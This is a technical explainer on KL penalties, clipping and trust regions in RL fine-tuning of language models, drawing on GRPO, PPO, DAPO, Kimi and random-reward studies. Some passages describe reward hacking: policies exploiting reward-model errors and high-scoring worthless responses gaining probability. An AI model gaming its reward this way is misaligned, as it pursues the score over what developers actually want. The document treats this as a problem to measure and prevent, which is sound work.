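Language model training can fail even with fresh data. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) used GRPO with exactly one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. Training improved at first and then collapsed, and the policy drifted far from the initial reference model. Any KL penalty to the reference model in these runs was too weak to prevent this. The paper attributes the collapse to the missing limit on updates.

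Numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer could also have contributed, since they can make training fail even with one update per batch. A single update can also be too large because the learning rate is too high or the batch is noisy. So not reusing batches removes only one of the reasons for a proximal constraint.

### What determines whether training needs each term

The results suggest that the need for a KL penalty to the reference model depends on how much developers can trust the reward, while the need for a limit on each policy update depends mainly on how much they reuse data. Both rules need some qualification.

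Developers can rely on the reward without a KL penalty to the reference model only if the reward covers everything they want the model to keep. A checker for final answers may be perfectly accurate and still ignore readability, safety and older skills. With a learned reward, developers need some way to stop the policy from moving too far from the reference model, but experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that early stopping can work as well as the penalty. Training fewer parameters may also help.

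The rule about rewards is an inference from separate studies, which differ in their models, tasks, optimizers and measures of success. None removes the KL penalty to the reference model while varying only the accuracy of the reward. The rule about data reuse was tested directly in DG, but only with small transformers. In the language model experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping in a setting where it rarely took effect, and Yang and colleagues changed clipping without removing it.

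In a better test, researchers would train copies of one language model on the same task, some rewarded by a reliable checker and others by learned reward models that imitate the checker with varying accuracy. For each reward, they would compare runs with and without an anchor, with and without a proximal constraint, and with one or several updates per batch. They would need to tune the learning rate separately for each combination and measure abilities unrelated to the task, since the checker can't detect their loss.

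Current practice roughly follows the two rules. Reasoning recipes based on DAPO drop the anchor and keep clipping, and common training software sets $\beta$ to zero by default. Other developers keep a small anchor where the reward is incomplete, as in *GUI-Libra*, or keep one but reset its reference, as in DeepSeek-R1. For RLHF with a learned reward, Ahmadian and colleagues recommend simpler policy gradient methods that keep the anchor and drop clipping.

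## Can a limit on step size still affect the final policy?

A limit on step size can still affect the final policy. The result that such a limit changes only the speed of training assumes exact updates and unlimited rounds. The result also doesn't determine which policy training reaches when several are equally good.

### Stopping before convergence

As shown earlier, exact steps without an anchor reach the best policy for an anchor coefficient of $\beta$ after $t$ rounds with step size $\eta$, when $t\eta = 1/\beta$. For a fixed number of rounds, a smaller step size therefore acts like a larger anchor coefficient. In the earlier example with three responses, the best response reaches a probability of 52% after 100 rounds if $\eta$ is 0.02, but only 21% if $\eta$ is 0.01. Stopping after those 100 rounds keeps the model near its starting point without a reference model, but nothing keeps it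 there if training resumes.

### Which of several equally good responses survives

A checker that scores answers 1 or 0 usually leaves many responses tied for the top score. Without a KL penalty to the reference model, any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward, so the update rule determines which mixture training reaches.

Suppose the starting policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is wrong and scores 0, while B and C are correct and score 1. Exact mirror descent multiplies the probabilities of B and C by the same factor in every round, so B stays three times as likely as C. The policy therefore approaches (0, 0.75, 0.25) for every positive step size. This is the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, 0.92 nats.

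This outcome depends on using KL as the proximal penalty. If each step instead penalized the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities, B and C would gain equal amounts, and training would end at (0, 0.6, 0.4), again regardless of step size.

Practical gradient updates may not preserve the starting proportions, because a common response's logit moves faster than a rare one's. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse the average behaviour of GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty. They find that the correct response with the highest starting probability eventually ends up with all of it. The table shows the example under very small gradient steps of this kind.

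| Probability of a correct answer | B and C, mirror descent | B and C, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% |
| 90% | 67.5%, 22.5% | 80%, 10% |
| 99% | 74.3%, 24.8% | 95%, 4% |
| 99.9% | 74.9%, 25.0% | 98.6%, 1.3% |

Both methods approach perfect accuracy, so this differs from coverage collapse, in which the best responses as a group become rare. But C might be the clearer solution, or use an approach that also works on harder problems, and the checker can't detect either advantage.

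A KL penalty to the starting policy removes the ambiguity. For any positive $\beta$, the best policy keeps B and C at 3 to 1, whatever algorithm finds it. However, the incentive to keep this ratio is weak. Moving all of C's probability to B adds only 0.29 nats to the KL from the starting policy, which is a penalty of 0.0003 in reward when $\beta$ is 0.001.

### How clipping can favour likely responses

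Random rewards are useful for detecting biases in an algorithm. If a coin toss decides each response's reward, the average advantage is zero for every response. Without clipping, the expected gradient is then also zero, and the policy does not change in Rad and colleagues' averaged model.

Clipping breaks this balance because it removes only the gradients that would move a ratio further out of range. On average, the remaining gradients therefore push ratios above 1.2 back down and ratios below 0.8 back up.

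Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, derive this bias and argue that it favours tokens that are already likely. Clipping would push down a token with a probability of 85% only if that probability reached 102%, which is impossible, so clipping can only push the token up. For a token with a probability of 2%, the downward push begins at 2.4%. A likely token can therefore keep a large random gain that a rare token would partly lose. Both pushes point back toward the previous policy, so any lasting shift must come from this difference in which random changes are kept.

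Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effects of the two limits on entropy. For one of the idealized updates they study, random rewards change the entropy at a position in proportion to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that a sampled token lies below the clipping range, $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over those tokens, and $H$ is the entropy. The other two symbols are the corresponding quantities for tokens above the range.

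For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 85%, 13% and 2% at some position. For the rarest token, $-\log\pi$ is 3.9, well above the entropy of 0.48 nats. Entropy therefore rises if clipping stops this token's probability from falling, and falls if clipping stops it from rising. These effects reverse when the clipped tokens are more likely than average. Park and colleagues argue that this seldom happens in pretrained language models, because a few tokens hold most of the probability at each position.

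The upper limit of a clipping range lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, so the net change depends on how often each one acts. Park and colleagues controlled entropy in training with real rewards by adjusting the two limits separately. Their analysis explains why DAPO's higher upper limit helps preserve variety, because raising that limit weakens its effect on entropy.

### Training on random rewards

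Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards of 1 or 0 assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers. They used no KL penalty and made eight updates on each batch of responses, so clipping could take effect.

The model couldn't run code, but 65% of its answers contained Python code before training. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 35% for answers without code. Training on random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Random rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which either didn't use code or did worse when they used it. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest that clipping strengthened a habit that happened to be useful in one family of models.

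They tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways: turning it off in the loss, making the minibatch as large as the whole batch, and making the batch as small as a minibatch. The last two leave one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. None of these changes produced a reliable improvement.

Further runs with different random seeds weakened this evidence. Without clipping in the loss, results varied greatly, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which could itself explain why they changed little. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of the paper, but in a February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation.

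### Was clipping the cause?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so accuracy could improve without a fall in entropy.

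They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This evidence is limited because the calculation compares typical sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped gradient averages to zero, so a much smaller but consistent bias could still matter over many updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, since they show that clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it may still contribute to one.

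Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit from random rewards because these rewards do them less damage. For a group of $G$ responses, $n$ of them correct, they define damage as the total advantage that correct responses lose when random rewards replace accurate ones. Its average is $n(G-n)/G$. With 16 responses, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so average damage alone can't explain why weak models benefit less. They add that when a model is mostly right, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. The average damage equals the total advantage that accurate rewards would give the correct responses, so random rewards give those responses no advantage on average, and the theory doesn't explain where the improvement comes from.

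Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems and that random rewards led the model to retrieve memorized answers. This is compatible with clipping bias, since the model is already likely to produce answers it has memorized. Shao and colleagues' results give some support to the memorization explanation. With random rewards, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 10.2 points, but most of the gains from uninformative or wrong rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended.

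Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, the researchers trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more specialized data. They ran each combination 16 times.

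| Source of responses | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the result depends on the model's existing abilities as well as the accuracy of the sampled responses. It also depends heavily on chance. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80% in one run, but gained only 4.5 points on average.

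The gain also depended on the prompt. When random tokens replaced the questions but the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. With random tokens alone, it never exceeded 23%. These experiments indicate that random updates can bring out abilities a model already has, but they don't isolate the effect of clipping.

There is better evidence that clipping affects results when the reward is real. In the DAPO experiments described earlier, training collapsed when noise changed which tokens were clipped. *Clipping Bottleneck* reports that noise of the same size in the advantages lowered the highest accuracy only from 37% to 36.8%. Exaggerating the updates of tokens inside the clipping range raised entropy without improving accuracy. These results come from finite runs, so they don't show that unlimited training would end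 at different policies.

### When steps are small enough

Clipping causes no bias if every ratio stays within the clipping range. Huang and colleagues meet this condition in a simplified setting by bounding the ratios with a strong KL penalty to a recent policy.

If steps are exact and rewards are 0 or 1, the ratio for every response and every token lies between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$. Clipping to the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 therefore never affects the step if $\eta$ is at most 0.18.

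Real gradient steps can still push some ratios out of the clipping range. In Chen and colleagues' runs, clipping affected about one token in a thousand at a low learning rate. Huang and colleagues show that clipping bias is avoidable, but not whether it mattered in the random-reward experiments.

Other effects of random rewards also depend on step size. Chen and colleagues prove that random rewards can change average entropy even without clipping. With two possible responses, entropy tends to fall if the more likely one has a probability below about 82%, and to rise otherwise. The change per step is proportional to $\eta^2$, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the total change. By the same reasoning, it also halves the variance of the policy's random drift. Two runs with the same $t\eta$ but different step sizes can therefore end differently when rewards are noisy,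 even if neither clips any tokens.

### The loss used for the Kimi models

With the average reward $\bar r_t$ in place of the normalizing constant, as described earlier, the loss for Kimi K1.5 and K2 is, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - r(x,y) + \bar r_t(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Huang and colleagues split this loss into two parts. The first is smallest when the policy equals the exact mirror descent target. The second, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi)^2/\eta^2$, adds an extra pull toward the previous policy.

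Xu and colleagues solve for the policy that minimizes the whole loss. If $s$ is the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one, their solution satisfies

$$s + c\,e^{s} = \eta\,(r - \bar r_t)$$

where $c$ is the same for every response to the prompt in that round. The term $c\,e^s$ is largest for responses that are gaining probability, so it restrains large increases the most. The effect is strongest when correct answers are rare. The next table follows a prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, an $\eta$ of 5, and a 1% chance of a correct answer at the start.

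| Round | Exact mirror descent | Exact minimum of the Kimi loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 16% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 99.997% | 99.1% |

With exact minimization, the extra pull doesn't change the end point. The left-hand side of the equation increases with $s$, so a higher-scoring response always gains relative to a lower-scoring one. Tied responses have the same $s$, so they keep their starting proportions. The example with A, B and C therefore still ends at (0, 0.75, 0.25).

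With rewards of 0 and 1, the policy passes through the same family of policies as mirror descent, but more slowly. With three or more reward levels, it generally leaves that family, so stopping training early can give a policy that no coefficient on the KL penalty to the reference model would produce.

The final policy would be different if the previous policy in the loss were never updated. Suppose a developer kept the starting model in the denominator and kept using its responses and average reward. Training would then solve only the first round's problem, and the resulting policy would answer correctly 16% of the time instead of 60%. The extra pull disappears at convergence only because the Kimi method keeps updating the previous policy.

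Huang and colleagues prove that the method can come as close as desired to the maximum reward in their simplified class of policies. They keep the effect of the extra pull small by reducing $\eta$ in proportion to the square root of the shortfall they accept from that maximum. Cutting this shortfall to a quarter then multiplies their bound on the number of gradient steps by about 128, compared with 64 for their version of PPO without clipping.

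In return, the Kimi loss is less sensitive to sampling noise. Suppose the program estimates the normalizing constant for the 1% prompt from 16 responses. In 85% of such samples, no response is correct and the estimate of $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z$ is zero. If one response is correct, the estimate jumps to 0.46, while the true value is 0.18. The average reward rises only from 0 to 0.06. With the estimated constant, one correct response would therefore set a target of cutting every wrong answer's probability tenfold, while with the average reward the target would be a cut of about a quarter.

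In Xu and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the loss with the average reward trained more stably than GRPO and gave better results. A practical run can therefore end at a better policy with the extra pull. Exact updates would lead to the same policy with or without it, but a few samples aren't enough to compute them.

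## What mistakes come from confusing the two?

Both restraints keep a policy near an earlier version of the same model, so they are easy to confuse. In *KL divergence or trust region?*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's course forum, a learner thought that PPO's trust region kept the model near its initial version, then read that the KL penalty does this, and asked why training needs both. A reply said that the trust region concerned "the PPO policy itself not the LLM". The learner objected that moving the PPO policy means moving the language model, which is correct because they are the same network. Nobody in the thread explained that the two terms compare this network with different earlier copies. The KL penalty uses a fixed copy, while the trust region uses one that the program replaces every round.

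### Calling the reference penalty a trust region

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls the KL penalty to the reference model "the trust region of RLHF". *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise calls the reference distribution "a language prior and a trust region".

Calling the penalty to the reference model a "trust region" is defensible if the region is fixed. In the ideal case, a penalty on distance from the reference has the same optimum as a limit on that distance. Wang and colleagues, in their work on uncertain reward models, explicitly define such a region as the set of policies within a chosen distance of the initial one, where developers trust the reward model.

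In TRPO, the trust region is where the advantage estimates are reliable, and its centre moves every round. The reference penalty doesn't reliably keep updates small, though someone who confuses it with a trust region may expect it to. If the policy has already moved far from the reference, a strong penalty can cause a large step back towards it.

The textbooks make the two meanings easy to confuse. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reference penalty a trust region, then soon afterwards explains that PPO's clipping and KL monitoring limit the size of updates. For unstable training, Bista's debugging table suggests looking at "KL spikes" and the clip fraction, but doesn't specify which KL. A spike in the KL from the previous policy means that one round moved the policy too far, whereas a spike in the KL from the reference can also come from a batch with unusually long responses, if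 the program sums over tokens. Before acting on advice about a "trust region", a developer should check whether the region is centred on the fixed reference or on the previous policy, which changes with each batch.

### Names and symbols that fit either policy

Vassoyan and colleagues write the fixed pretrained model as $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, which is PPO's symbol for the policy at the start of a round. Their training algorithm doesn't use a probability ratio, so the symbol has only one meaning in their paper. But if a developer copies their penalty into a PPO program and uses the program's stored "old" probabilities, it becomes a proximal penalty. With one update per batch, the current and old probabilities are equal whenever the program computes the penalty, so the penalty's gradient is always zero. The run then has no working KL penalty, even though the coefficient is positive and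 the program reports no error.

The same paper uses $\alpha$ for the penalty's coefficient and $\beta$ for the exponent on the pretrained model's certainty, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty at uncertain tokens. He et al. use clearer notation, with $\beta$ for the penalty to the reference and $\lambda$ for the penalty to the previous policy.

Ordinary words cause similar trouble:

- Schulman and colleagues report a KL of about 0.02 between the updated policy and the "initial policy", meaning the policy before one update. Their plot shows the first update of a run, so the policy before the update really was the initial one. From the second round on, the same label would be wrong. A footnote also calls the policy before each update the "original" policy.
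- Lambert calls the previous parameters the "reference" policy when explaining single-update training. The formula that follows contains a separate $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes its reference policy as frozen, but uses the SFT model in the first iteration and the previously fine-tuned checkpoint in later ones. The reference is fixed within an iteration and moves between iterations, so repeated training amounts to a series of reference resets.

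The formula alone may not show which KL is being measured. Vassoyan and colleagues estimate their KL penalty to the fixed reference model as half the squared difference between two log-probabilities. Lambert's example PPO code uses the same expression for a logged value called `approx_kl`, which measures distance from the previous policy. To tell them apart, a reader has to check which model supplied the second log-probability and when the program replaces that model.

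### Comparing target KLs

PPO's adaptive penalty and the 2019 language model experiments both adjust a coefficient to reach a "target KL", but the targets measure different things.

| | PPO's adaptive penalty | 2019 language model experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.003, 0.01 or 0.03 nats | 6, 8 or 10 nats |
| Distance from | The previous policy | The original model |
| Order | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
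| Counted over | One action, on average | A whole response |
| Movement covered | One round | The run so far |

A KL target of 8 is not 800 times looser than a target of 0.01, because the 8 is in nats per response over the whole run and the 0.01 is in nats per token for each round. For a 24-token response, 0.01 nats per token is 0.24 nats per response. If every round moved the policy by that amount in the same direction, the KL from the original model would grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds and reach 8 nats after about six. If the moves were in unrelated directions, it would take about 33 rounds. With 1,000-token responses, a single round at 0.01 nats per token would move the policy by 10 nats, which exceeds the target of 8.

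Using either KL target in place of the other would ruin a run. An average KL of 8 nats per token from the previous policy means that the previous policy's tokens have typically become about 3,000 times less likely under the new one, so a target of 8 in PPO's controller would hardly limit the update. A target of 0.01 nats per response from the original model would leave almost no room to learn, because it allows about as much change as shifting one choice between two words from 50/50 to 57/43.

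The order of the arguments is an unreliable clue to which KL an author means. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a robot-control model with PPO and penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, where the reference is a frozen SFT model. This is an anchor penalty, but its arguments are in the order that PPO uses for the KL with the previous policy. That order suits the paper's aim of having the policy imitate the reference, and Lambert notes that it is closer to the objectives used in distillation and behaviour cloning.

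### Expecting clipping to preserve the original model

Clipping discourages movement away from the policy at the start of the round, however much that policy has already changed. Wang and colleagues list the PPO paper among methods that keep a policy near "an initial, reference, or behavior policy", but PPO's clipping discourages movement away only from the behavior policy, the one that generated the data. Lambert identifies the right policy but writes that clipping "bounds" the drift from it. That is too strong, because clipping doesn't by itself impose TRPO's formal KL limit, as Rane and colleagues point out.

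Even if every probability ratio stayed within the clipping range, small increases would compound over the rounds, so a tighter range only delays reward hacking. If a worthless but high-scoring response starts at a probability of 0.1%, halving the range from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the earliest round in which it can reach 50% from 35 to 66. Clipping depends only on the advantage and the probability ratio, so it works the same way whether a high score reflects a real improvement or an error in the reward.

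Slower updates can reduce the damage in a run of fixed length, and Gao and colleagues suspected that PPO's limit had helped in this way. But a low clip fraction is not evidence that the model still resembles its original version. Developers need to measure the KL from that version and have a person, or an evaluator not used in training, judge the responses.

### Assuming that "KL-free" training has no step limit

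A recipe described as "KL-free" usually lacks a KL penalty to a fixed reference model, but it may still limit each policy update. DAPO has no such penalty, yet according to Lambert it takes 16 gradient steps per batch, so its clipping can take effect on every step after the first. Proximal KL applies a KL penalty in every round but has no fixed reference, so it is also a mistake to assume that any recipe with a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed model.

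The clipping range alone doesn't show whether a step limit is active. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used four PPO update iterations per batch for its 8B and 70B models, but only one for its 405B model, to keep training stable. If each iteration was a single gradient step, clipping could act in the two smaller runs but not in the largest. Making fewer updates would then have partly limited how far the largest model's policy moved on each batch, as people expect clipping to do.

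A useful description of an RLHF recipe therefore gives the coefficient on the KL penalty to the reference model, the clipping range, the number of gradient steps per batch and the learning rate. The learning rate limits how far the policy moves even when the penalty and clipping are inactive.

### Dropping the anchor because each batch gets one update

The policy can drift far from its starting point even when training makes only one update per batch. Every response then comes from the current policy, but each update changes that policy, and there may be thousands of updates. It is therefore a mistake to infer that fresh data makes the KL penalty to the reference model unnecessary.

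Lambert concludes that when clipping never applies, the KL penalty to the reference model becomes the main explicit restraint. Lambert's simplified objective for that case omits clipping but keeps the penalty. The penalty still matters because fresh data can't make up for a reward that leaves out something developers care about.

Drift is also worth measuring when $\beta$ is zero. Lambert describes experiments in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared how much models forgot after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning. The KL between the initial and trained models accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), even though the researchers measured this KL on prompts from the new task. This correlation may not hold equally well in every setting, but it suggests that developers can use the KL from the initial model as an early sign of lost abilities, before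 they test for them. Without the KL penalty, they usually have to compute this KL separately, using saved checkpoints.

### Reading a convergence theorem as a guarantee of maximum reward

A theorem about "KL-regularized policy optimization" can be about either kind of penalty. If the KL is to a fixed reference, the theorem usually proves convergence to the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that this is not unconstrained reward maximization. In the earlier example with three responses and a $\beta$ of 1, training converges geometrically to a policy that gives the best response only 21% of the time.

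If a theorem measures the KL from the previous policy, it may well guarantee the maximum reward in the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays near its original version. Titles and abstracts seldom make clear which KL is used. For instance, Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* measures the KL from the sampler.

The statement of a theorem normally shows which KL it uses. If the second policy in the KL has an iteration number, such as $\pi_t$, the penalty is proximal. If the theorem bounds a shortfall, it also matters whether that shortfall includes the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a language model may give every sequence a positive probability that is still astronomically small. A theorem's condition that the reference covers every good response can therefore hold formally even if training never samples one.

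### Transferring an ablation of "the KL term"

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO greatly raised the error in Kaddour's experiments, while adding one slightly lowered accuracy in *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization*. These results don't conflict, and neither can be used to predict the other, because Kaddour's penalty was proximal (it limited each policy update) and the other was an anchor (it kept the policy close to a fixed reference model).

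Two penalties with the same ideal optimum can still give different results. Ackermann and colleagues found this when they compared reference resets with a matching schedule of weaker penalties. In their 1,500-step training runs of a one-billion-parameter model, longer periods between resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL. An ablation of the KL penalty with resets therefore tests a particular reset schedule as well as the penalty.

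The same caution applies within a single project. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, removing the penalty in the first iteration would test the effect of anchoring to the SFT model, while removing it later would test the effect of a penalty to a more recent checkpoint. Before applying an ablation result to another system, one should check which policies the KL compares, how often each changes, and whether clipping was active in both versions of the experiment.

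### Diagnosing a training run

Developers can tell most of these problems apart by logging both KLs, the clip fraction, the training reward and an independent measure of quality. The KL from the previous policy is normally zero before the round's first update, so they should measure it after the last one.

The size of the logged KL can help identify what was logged. With the formula in Lambert's code, a batch in which every token's probability ratio is 1.2 gives a value of 0.017. A value of 5 would mean that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 24. Either the update was enormous or the logged value is something else, such as a total per response or the distance from the reference.

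"Clip fraction" also has two definitions. Lambert defines it as the share of samples whose ratio is outside the clipping range, and warns that some of these samples still have a gradient. The example code in Lambert's book counts only tokens for which clipping changes the loss, so it can give a lower figure for the same batch.

True quality is the hardest of these to measure. Held-out human ratings measure it best, but a reward model not used in training can help. Lambert also lists visible signs of overoptimization, including repeated text, unexpected changes of language and too many special characters.

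Raising $\beta$ may not help when quality falls. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain in true quality. Several causes can produce similar logs, so the patterns below are starting points for an investigation.

| KL to reference | KL to previous policy | Clip fraction | Training reward and true quality | Likely cause | What to change |
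|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Small | Low | Reward rises, quality falls | The policy exploits reward errors in small steps | Improve the reward, stop earlier or raise $\beta$ |
| Jumps | Spikes | High | Both fall | Updates are too large | Lower the learning rate or make fewer updates per batch |
| Levels off above zero | Near zero | Near zero | Both level off | The anchor may be balancing the reward | If the reward is reliable, lower $\beta$ or reset the reference |
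| Rises slowly | Small | High | Both rise slowly | Clipping may be removing useful gradients | Widen the range slightly or make fewer updates per batch |
| Rises | Zero before each update | Zero | Both rise | Each batch gets one update, so clipping is inactive | No setting; log the KL after the update |
| Any pattern | Above zero before a round's first update | Sometimes above zero | Any pattern | The stored probabilities come from an old or numerically different sampler | Update the sampler more often or correct for the difference |
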